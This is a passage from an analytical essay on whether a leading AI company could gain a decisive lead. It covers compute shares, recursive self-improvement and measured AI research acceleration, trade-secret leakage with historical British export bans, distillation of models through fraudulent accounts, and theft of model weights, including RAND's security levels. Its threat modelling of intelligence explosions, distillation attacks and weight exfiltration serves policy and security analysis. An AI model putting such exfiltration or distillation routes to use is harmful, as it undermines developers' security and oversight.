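The conversion so far is based on both companies having the same computing power. Epoch AI's explorer gives estimates of the computing power that the five American developers with the most were using in December 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimate for OpenAI was the highest, at 1.74 million, but the uncertainty is large enough that Google DeepMind may have had more.

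A leader with R times as much computing power as its rival, as well as better software, has an overall lead of

T = [L × log(s) + log(R)] / [log(s) + log(h)]

The table uses the original growth rates, 3 for software and 5 for hardware, and assumes every company devotes the same share of its chips to training.

| Rival | H100-equivalents | OpenAI's advantage | Added to OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
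| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.1-fold | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.5-fold | 1.7 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 1.8-fold | 2.5 months |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 2.8-fold | 4.6 months |

If OpenAI also had a three-year software lead over SpaceXAI, its overall lead would be about 1.6 years instead of 1.2. To be three years ahead, it would need 125 (5³) times as much computing power as its rival. Even a company that controlled all of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents, would have 125 times as much only if its rival had fewer than 130,000. OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023.

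No company is close to such control. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power at 10 to 15 per cent, and the five developers' combined share at probably less than half. Companies also rent computing power to rivals, as when xAI agreed in 2026 to let Anthropic use its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. A competitor with enough money could still get hardware, although the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year.

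The companies that control the most AI hardware are mostly ones that rent it to others. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Their large supply contracts protect them from losing capacity to other customers, but a company that tried to dominate the world from rented data centres would depend on the owners to keep the machines running.

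Google is the best candidate for a private hardware advantage. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* credits it with about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, three-quarters of it in chips that Google designed itself. Other big cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. But Google rents many of its chips to customers, including Anthropic, and uses others for work such as recommending content. If it had given DeepMind all of its roughly 4 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, DeepMind would have had 2.3 times as much computing power as OpenAI. By the formula, that advantage is worth less than four months. The move might hurt Anthropic more, since Anthropic would lose part of its own supply.

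Governments and shortages can also limit who can buy hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. These restrictions give American companies an advantage over Chinese ones but not over each other. Three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and in October 2025 SK Hynix said that customers had already claimed its entire memory output for 2026. Around the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. In a shortage, a company that reserved memory and electricity early can expand while a rival with just as much money has to wait.

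A small advantage in growth could eventually matter more than any of these. Epoch AI imagines OpenAI and Anthropic starting with a combined 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadrupling it every year, while the world total triples. After five years they would have about 80 per cent. If a rival's hardware and software both tripled every year, the faster growth would by then have added about eight months to each company's lead over it. The two companies would still be competing with each other.

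### The guess about slowing chips

In 2019 the commenter guessed that progress in chips was slowing while progress in software was speeding up. Evidence from the following year supported the view that software was improving faster than hardware. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that between 2012 and 2019 better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous image classifier, by a factor of 44. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, software accounted for 61 per cent of the combined gain, so a three-year lead in software alone would have been worth about 1.8 years of combined progress.

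Since then, improvement in chips has not clearly slowed. An 11-fold gain in seven years is about 41 per cent a year, and performance per dollar is now growing by 49 per cent a year, though the two measures are not identical. The recent gains were uneven. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The larger mistake was to leave out spending. Even if each chip had improved more slowly, developers would have used far more computation, because they bought many more chips and ran them for longer. The commenter was probably right that software progress would speed up, since most estimates for recent years are above threefold a year, but the estimates are too uncertain to show by how much. With software improving sixfold a year and training computation growing fivefold, the two contribute about equally, so hardware is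 still too important to ignore.

That could change if spending doesn't grow fast enough. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leading developers use most of the world's supply, they could keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if that spending more than doubled annually.

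If growth in training computation also slowed to 2.5 times a year while software kept improving at 3 times a year, a three-year software lead would be worth 1.6 years instead of 1.2. The commenter's prediction would then come true, but because budgets slowed rather than chips. But if the biggest software gains need ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, software would slow down too, and the leader would benefit less.

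## Whether a lead grows when AI does the research

The calculations so far assume that software improves at a steady rate. But AI companies now use their own models for much of their research, so a company with a better model may also improve it faster. The commenter who imagined a company sent back in time saw this as an advantage for the leader.

If capability doubles every year, a company half a year ahead is always 1.4 times as capable as its follower. That ratio grows if growth speeds up as capability rises. Suppose a company's capability is 1/τ, where τ is the number of years until the formula gives infinity. Its growth rate then equals its capability, so a company that becomes ten times as capable also grows ten times as fast. A follower half a year behind on the same curve has capability 1/(τ + 0.5), so the leader is (τ + 0.5)/τ times as capable.

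| Time the leader has left | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| Half a year | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A tenth of a year | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| A hundredth of a year | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The follower is never more than half a year behind, yet the leader goes from slightly better to 51 times as capable.

Capability can't grow to infinity, because a shortage of chips, power or data will eventually end the acceleration. The follower then catches up. If capability can't rise above 100, for example, the follower reaches that limit half a year after the leader. But for about five of those six months, the leader is still more than ten times as capable as the follower. That might be enough for a company that could use its advantage within five months.

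### When progress feeds on itself

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky was less sure of this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further an AI improves by putting its added intelligence back into research.

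*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a condition that researchers could measure. The condition depends on E, the percentage by which new improvements arrive faster when software becomes 1 per cent better and the number of human researchers and chips stays fixed. If E is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if E is below 1, growth slows down.

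The curve in the table has an E of 2. With an E of 0.5, capability would grow with the square of time, and a lead of half a year would matter less and less. The leader would be four times as capable as the follower after one year but only 1.1 times as capable after ten.

Cunningham and colleagues break E into parts:

E = a + b × c

Here a is the effect of past progress on the pace of new discoveries, b is the effect of more capable AI on that pace, and c is the effect of better software on AI's capability. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. Studies of software's history, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, give the same result. So an intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up research enough to make up the difference. Full automation of research does not guarantee this, contrary to what Good thought.

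Even an E above 1 may not last. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that step 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost by only about half. Some improvements also have a low limit. Code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up the parts of research it is good at until the other parts limit progress. The need for chips to run experiments could also end a spurt.

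AI might also get much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but not at much else. A leader could then be 51 times as capable as its rivals at writing efficient code but only slightly ahead at running a factory or predicting what a foreign government will do.

### How large an explosion might be

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the non-profit research organisation Forethought, considers what would follow if AI could do all AI research. It distinguishes improvements in software, in chip design and in the number of chips that factories produce. Progress in each can speed up further progress, but at different rates, and companies will probably automate the faster ones earlier. If AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, Forethought expects an intelligence explosion driven largely by software, which would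 raise the risk that one laboratory or government gains a decisive strategic advantage. This kind of explosion also suits a company best, because it doesn't have to build factories first.

Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at Forethought, has suggested that AI capabilities might rise a thousandfold in a year, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. He points out that perhaps fewer than a hundred people are behind the biggest innovations in AI today, whereas a company whose researchers were AIs could run millions of copies of them. If the thousandfold rise came at a steady exponential rate, a company half a year ahead would be about 32 times as capable as its rival. Transformer also cites interviews with AI researchers suggesting that progress could become two to 20 times faster. A half-year lead would then equal one to ten years of progress at the old pace.

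These figures are for AI progress, and technology as a whole would probably speed up less. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They reason that the amount of thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount done by people, so total research effort will jump once the two are similar in size. A century of progress in a decade is about ten times the old pace. At that speed, by Kokotajlo's rule, a company would still need a three-year lead.

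The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion soon. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he responds to the idea of running millions of copies of an AI. He finds that extra agents solve many problems faster but do little to make harder problems solvable, and that the benefit shrinks very quickly as their number grows. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas object on grounds of cost. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last.

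The same article includes an opposing argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to improve at AI research as suddenly as it did at mathematics. Within a few years, AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research is similar work, since much of it consists of applying known ideas with great persistence.

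### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive for the process to continue without more people or chips. By their figures, 15 per cent more research effort makes software about 15 per cent better, which is worth roughly one more point.

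To estimate how much AI helps, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, reported by The Decoder, the median estimate was that Claude multiplied their output by four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

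Other estimates of the productivity gain are lower. In a survey by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported a median increase in the value of their work of 1.4 to 2 times. In July, METR considered Anthropic's claim that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, this implies that each now does about 2.3 to 2.9 times as much research. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. These estimates give very different answers when applied to the same 16 points.

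| Productivity gain | Gain per point | How much stronger the feedback must be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic employees) | 9 per cent | 1.8 times |
| 2.3 to 2.9 times (METR, from code output) | 5 to 7 per cent | 2.3 to 3 times |
| 1.4 to 2 times (METR's survey) | 2 to 4 per cent | 3.6 to 7.3 times |

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback must become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. METR's survey implies a similar figure, so he and Cunningham and colleagues may disagree mostly about how much AI has helped researchers so far.

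The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If it instead grows tenfold a year, the Epoch AI newsletter's best guess, the threshold drops from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, and the gain that Anthropic's employees reported would already exceed it. But research effort has probably been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is very loose, according to two of them writing for METR, who say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

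### What Anthropic's records show

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and leading work under human supervision falls short of replacing the supervisor. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In that September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling due to AI. It did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

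Outside researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Naam's argument in September that there was no sign of an acceleration no longer seems right, at least for Anthropic.

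METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the current acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it, which would mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

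The estimate is fragile, however. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress in messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure.

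Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, though the company told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The size of a lead depends heavily on that "if". If progress settles at twice the old pace, growth is exponential again. A half-year lead then gives the same advantage a one-year lead used to, and it stops widening. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those reports are accurate, the doubling would meet the 15 per cent condition as long as the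 new model scored no more than about five points above Mythos 5. But these were informal polls, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

AI has done less well when working alone. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest to people. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contestants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR gave each model up to $10,000 to improve on a recent record, but the models made only small contributions, The Decoder reports.

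### Whether rivals speed up at the same time

The ratio in the first table grows because each company's speed depends on its own AI, so the follower speeds up only when it reaches the leader's present level, half a year later. If both companies can use the same AI for research, they speed up together and the lead in time shrinks, as in Kokotajlo's corrected ideas model.

Suppose a leader is half a year ahead and its progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. If its rival continues at the old pace, the leader will be 1.4 years ahead after another year. If the rival speeds up equally on the same day, the lead falls to about three months. A company that sells its best research assistant to everyone therefore helps close the gap. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased, so its rivals could not use them. But OpenAI is automating its own research too and aims to have an AI researcher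 by March 2028.

A leader also has to keep its methods secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had withheld the causes of its speed-up partly because publishing them might give others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He evidently thinks rivals could copy at least some of what makes Anthropic faster.

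Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that at the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Nobody outside the company can verify either promise. If Anthropic keeps them and its rivals don't wait, the six weeks alone would shrink a half-year lead by almost a quarter. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. American companies would then lose no ground to one another, but Chinese developers, who were about seven months behind on average, according to Epoch AI, would have two or three months to catch up.

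## How long a company can keep its secrets

Kokotajlo's third claim is that leaks will not speed up as much as technological progress does. But a company has several kinds of secrets, and some are harder to keep and more damaging to lose than others.

| What rivals get | How it usually escapes | What they still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that something is possible | The company announces or sells it | Find a method and make it work |
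| The general method | Publication, departing staff, conversation | Work out the details |
| Detailed know-how | Departing staff, stolen files, suppliers | Train a model |
| The trained model | Theft | Find enough chips to run it |

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. It gave few details and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, 130 days later. DeepSeek had at least learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked. It is hard to say how much time this saved, because DeepSeek had been using reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics since early 2024.

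A general method is often short enough for an engineer to remember and take to a new employer. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid staff from joining a competitor. Google published the transformer in 2017, but it would have struggled to keep the idea secret for long anyway, since all eight of the paper's authors had left by 2023.

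Detailed know-how is harder to transfer. It includes thousands of small choices about data and settings, and experience in fixing training runs that go wrong. A rival that steals the leader's model doesn't need most of this at first, because it immediately has a model as capable as the leader's. The leader still knows better how to build the next model, so it can pull ahead again, unless the stolen model is good enough to do the rival's research too.

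### Britain's ban on exporting machines

Britain tried to keep its machines and skilled workers at home. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists a series of laws on textile technology that began in 1695, and others covering metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather equipment. Under a 1749 law, anyone who recruited a skilled worker for a foreign employer faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

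Foreign governments recruited skilled British workers anyway. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who worked for the French government for several decades. He collected English tools, samples and technical details, and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France. Samuel Slater, who had supervised work at an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and rebuilt Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery in Rhode Island, largely from memory. His mill was running by the end of 1790, about 19 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill.

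Emigrants were supposed to swear that they were not skilled workers, but not all took this seriously. Jeremy quotes a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools. American customs officers asked how he had left without swearing a false oath. Mearbeck answered with a seventeenth-century poem's joke that whoever demands an oath is responsible for it. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

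Machines were bulkier than people, but they also left Britain illegally. In February 1825 a member of Parliament said that customs officers found it very difficult to tell which machines the law allowed, and that exporters had shipped many banned ones in the past year. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he added that France charged a 35 per cent duty on machines that Britain allowed to leave, but made things easier for an importer who swore that his machine had been smuggled. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's article, says that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

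Parliament lifted the ban on skilled workers emigrating in 1824 but kept export controls on many machines until 1843. A mechanic could legally move abroad and build the machines he was not allowed to export. One member argued in 1826 that this encouraged Britain's most useful machine makers to leave (Hansard). Another, Joseph Hume, said the export controls forced other countries to make machines they would otherwise have bought from Britain (Hansard). Jeremy concludes that the policy became increasingly self-contradictory and impossible to enforce.

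The people of Nottingham petitioned Parliament to keep the bans, citing the "immense advantages" that manufacturers gained from having the machines to themselves (Hansard). In the 1826 debate, the member who wanted to free the trade argued that Britain's lead did not depend on secrecy, because large factories also needed its coal, iron, canals and capital, which foreigners could not smuggle out. Foreign manufacturers often needed British engineers as well, since a machine or a set of designs was frequently not enough by itself (Grace's Guide, *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*). An AI company with far more chips than its rivals might similarly keep its lead for a while even if its methods leaked.

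Britain had to watch every port and every skilled worker, whereas a company can decide who enters its buildings and who can open its files. This control is an advantage, as Kokotajlo argued, but modern companies have not used it very well.

### How quickly companies learn each other's secrets

The standard evidence is a 1985 survey of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield. He found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned the details of how it worked within about a year of its development.

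A company that learns how a rival's product works still needs time and money to copy it. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises earlier research in which Mansfield and his colleagues studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators needed 65 per cent of the money and 70 per cent of the time that the original had taken. At that rate, if a product took two years to develop and an imitator started work when the details leaked a year after it came out, the copy would appear about 2.4 years after the original.

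The products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation took either less than 40 per cent as long as the original development or longer than it. For one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that no patent revealed. Patents gave limited protection, since competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years.

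Companies can also be slow to use knowledge that isn't secret. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how long American firms take to cite one another's work. The most common lag averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures don't contradict Mansfield's, because firms may know about a discovery long before they cite it. But they do suggest that a leader keeps some of its advantage after a rival hears of an idea.

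Companies sometimes give their secrets away deliberately. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 American steel firms that melted scrap in small mills. Ten of the firms routinely traded private know-how with other producers, including direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would phone someone at another firm, who would usually help if the information was not vital and the caller might be able to return the favour. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free.

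One firm did keep its method for rolling an unusual steel shape secret for several years, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. It lost the secret when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated the sales department. Quanex, the only firm in von Hippel's study that didn't trade know-how, said it had nothing to learn from the others, but some of them disagreed. A leading AI company that stopped its engineers from talking to outsiders would likewise keep more of its own secrets but learn fewer from other companies.

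### Whether leaks speed up with technology

The number of secret ideas a company can hold is roughly the number it finds each year multiplied by the years each one stays secret. The total stops growing once old secrets leak as fast as the company finds new ones. Suppose again that the industrial-era world finds 10 useful ideas a year, that a company finds 30 per cent of all new ideas, and that it needs a lead of 300 ideas to dominate. The table compares what happens if secrets always last a year, as Mansfield's survey suggests, with what happens if leaks speed up along with everything else.

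| Pace of progress | Ideas the company finds in a year | Hoard if secrets last one year | Hoard if leaks speed up equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 times faster | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| 100 times faster | 300 | 300 | 3 |

So the argument depends on Kokotajlo's third claim, because the company never gains the necessary lead if leaks keep pace with technology. If they don't, a company that can keep secrets for a year gains that lead at the fastest pace in his range. At ten times the industrial pace, it would have to keep every secret for ten years.

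Kokotajlo expected spying tools to improve at least as fast as AI in general. But defences would improve too, and a human spy would still have to get hired and promoted at the company. He therefore imagined a future in which spying is more valuable than ever, but successful spying increases by less than 10 to 100 times.

Automated research might also reduce the number of people who know anything worth stealing, and the AI systems doing the research can't leave to work for a competitor. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year. If 1,000 people know it, the chance that it stays secret for three years is only about 5 per cent (0.999^3,000). If 100 people know it, the chance is 74 per cent. The 0.1 per cent is invented, and real people don't leak independently of one another, but the example shows how much secrecy depends on the number of people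 who know.

Rediscovery is a more serious problem for the claim, because it requires no spy. A rival that would have needed five years to find an idea at the industrial pace will need six months if research is ten times faster. If rivals rediscover every idea, the company in the table can never keep more than 15 ideas secret at once, whatever the pace of research and however loyal its staff. Its best chance of keeping more is that rivals are researching something else.

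Commenters under the 2019 essay discussed whether thieves would learn to use stolen technology faster if innovation sped up. One said that 30 years was plenty of time to understand a leaked technology during the Industrial Revolution, but that a team that stole a leader's source code might not learn to use it as skilfully as the leader in three years, let alone 0.3. Another expected learning to speed up with innovation, since the thief could use automated tests to see how the code behaved and adapt much of it without understanding it closely. This commenter allowed that engineers might still need time to develop an intuition for the code, and the first agreed that this was the bottleneck.

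This objection favours the leader only while people do the learning. A rival whose AI can read and test a large program in an afternoon doesn't need its engineers to acquire the same intuition. So automation reduces the number of people who can leak a secret, but it also makes a leaked secret easier to use.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Rivals can distil a model that a company sells access to, by collecting many of its answers and training their own models on them. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this, and in February 2026 it told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used disguised routes to get around its restrictions. DeepSeek had already told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, although its training data from the web might have included text written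 by OpenAI's models.

Anthropic published more detailed accusations that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. It also said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and other technical traces, but outsiders can't check its evidence.

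If this account is right, distillation already happens at machine speed. The firms Mansfield studied took about a year to learn how a new product worked, but a rival can start collecting a new model's answers the day the model is released.

It is less clear how much of the lead this removes. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed human raters at first, but had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. They closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well.

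DeepSeek's own experiments with R1 gave a result much more favourable to imitation. DeepSeek trained one model of 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and another of the same size on examples generated mostly with R1. On a difficult American mathematics competition, the first solved 47 per cent of the problems, the second 73 per cent, and the much larger R1 80 per cent. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, so the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot would be a substantial collection. But DeepSeek could copy R1's complete reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic largely hide from their customers.

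Imitation is also better for catching up than for overtaking. DeepSeek concluded that surpassing the best existing models would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Distillation may explain some of how quickly Chinese developers have caught up, though not necessarily much of it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months, and takes this as a sign that technological leads in AI don't last. But Chinese laboratories have also developed their own methods, so the shrinking gap doesn't show how much they copied.

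### Stolen files and stolen models

The clearest criminal case so far involves data-centre hardware and software. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account while working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he was founding. He began in May 2022, and Google first noticed suspicious uploads in December 2023. The prosecution may discourage others, but it came far too late to protect a lead of a few months.

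Competitors make similar accusations against one another. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, for allegedly copying confidential files about its Grok models. It then sued OpenAI for allegedly recruiting xAI employees to obtain secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the case against OpenAI because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself.

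A trained model is a much more compact target for thieves than a company's know-how. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy it in just over two hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. At one megabyte a second, the same theft would take nearly 12 days, giving the company more time to notice.

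*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
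| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

A company that seemed close to dominating the world would be a top priority for foreign intelligence services, so it would need level 5 security. Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could reach that level in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic repeated this judgment in February 2026, when it explained why it could not promise such protection by itself. In May 2025 it had introduced stricter security for its most capable models, including limits on outgoing data, but it did not claim that these measures would stop states that specifically targeted the company.

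Kokotajlo now seems to doubt that AI companies can keep their models from a determined state. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, he called it "quite plausible" that China would steal a leading American model. He said security staff at these companies assumed the Chinese government had already got in, and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it". The staff, he said, saw their job as making theft difficult and annoying. He also thought companies were avoiding stronger security because it would slow them down. His account is second-hand and he doesn't name his sources, and access to a company's network doesn't prove that anyone has taken a model. But his account fits RAND's assessment, and it suggests that a company would struggle to keep everything to itself for three years.

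The claim that leaks won't speed up is most plausible for know-how that people carry in their heads. It is much less plausible for an AI model, because one theft can transfer years of work, and the reward for stealing a model grows with the company's lead.

### Sharing with a host state

A company that wants its government to use its technology has to give access to officials, soldiers and contractors, and some agencies will want a copy of the model on their own classified networks. In the invented example above, telling 900 government employees a secret that 100 people already know cuts the chance of keeping it for three years from 74 per cent to 5 per cent.

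Governments can vet these people and watch for foreign spies better than most companies can, but they still fail to prevent some leaks. Edward Snowden copied a huge number of files from the National Security Agency in 2013 while working as a contractor. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group for months before the authorities arrested him in April 2023.

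Trusted partners have already leaked trained models. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the first version of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked a copy of one of Mistral's models.

Military use adds the risk of capture. Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and displayed what it described as a working copy less than three years later. A drone that operates without a radio link has to carry its AI on board, so an enemy that recovers one may get the model as well as the aircraft, although probably a smaller model than the company's best.

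## Implementation lag and when it shortens a lead

A leak does the most harm during the implementation lag, before the leader has put its technology into wide use. In this period, engineers adapt the technology to a purpose, factories produce it in quantity, people learn to use it, and institutions reorganise around it. Some of this work can overlap; for example, crews can train while factories build. But if one part takes two years, hurrying the others won't bring the lag below two years.

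### How a lag affects a lead

Suppose a leader has a new technology today and needs A years to put it into use. A follower would develop the same technology L years from now, or could get it through a leak after K years, and would then need B years to put it into use. The follower starts at L or K, whichever comes first, so the leader is the only one using the technology for

min(L, K) + B − A years.

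The table applies this to a leader with a three-year lead.

| | Leader starts using it | Follower starts using it | Period of sole use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak, both need two years | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 years |
| Leak after one year, both need two years | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year |
| Leak after one year, follower needs only one year | Year 2 | Year 2 | None |

If nothing leaks and both sides take equally long to put the technology to use, the leader still has three years alone with it, but those years start two years later. So a lag by itself only delays the advantage. It shortens the advantage if secrets leak in the meantime, or if the follower puts the technology to use faster, perhaps by copying what worked for the leader. The formula leaves out the risks that rivals will use the lag to build defences, form an alliance or attack, and that something better will make the technology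 obsolete before it reaches the leader's forces.

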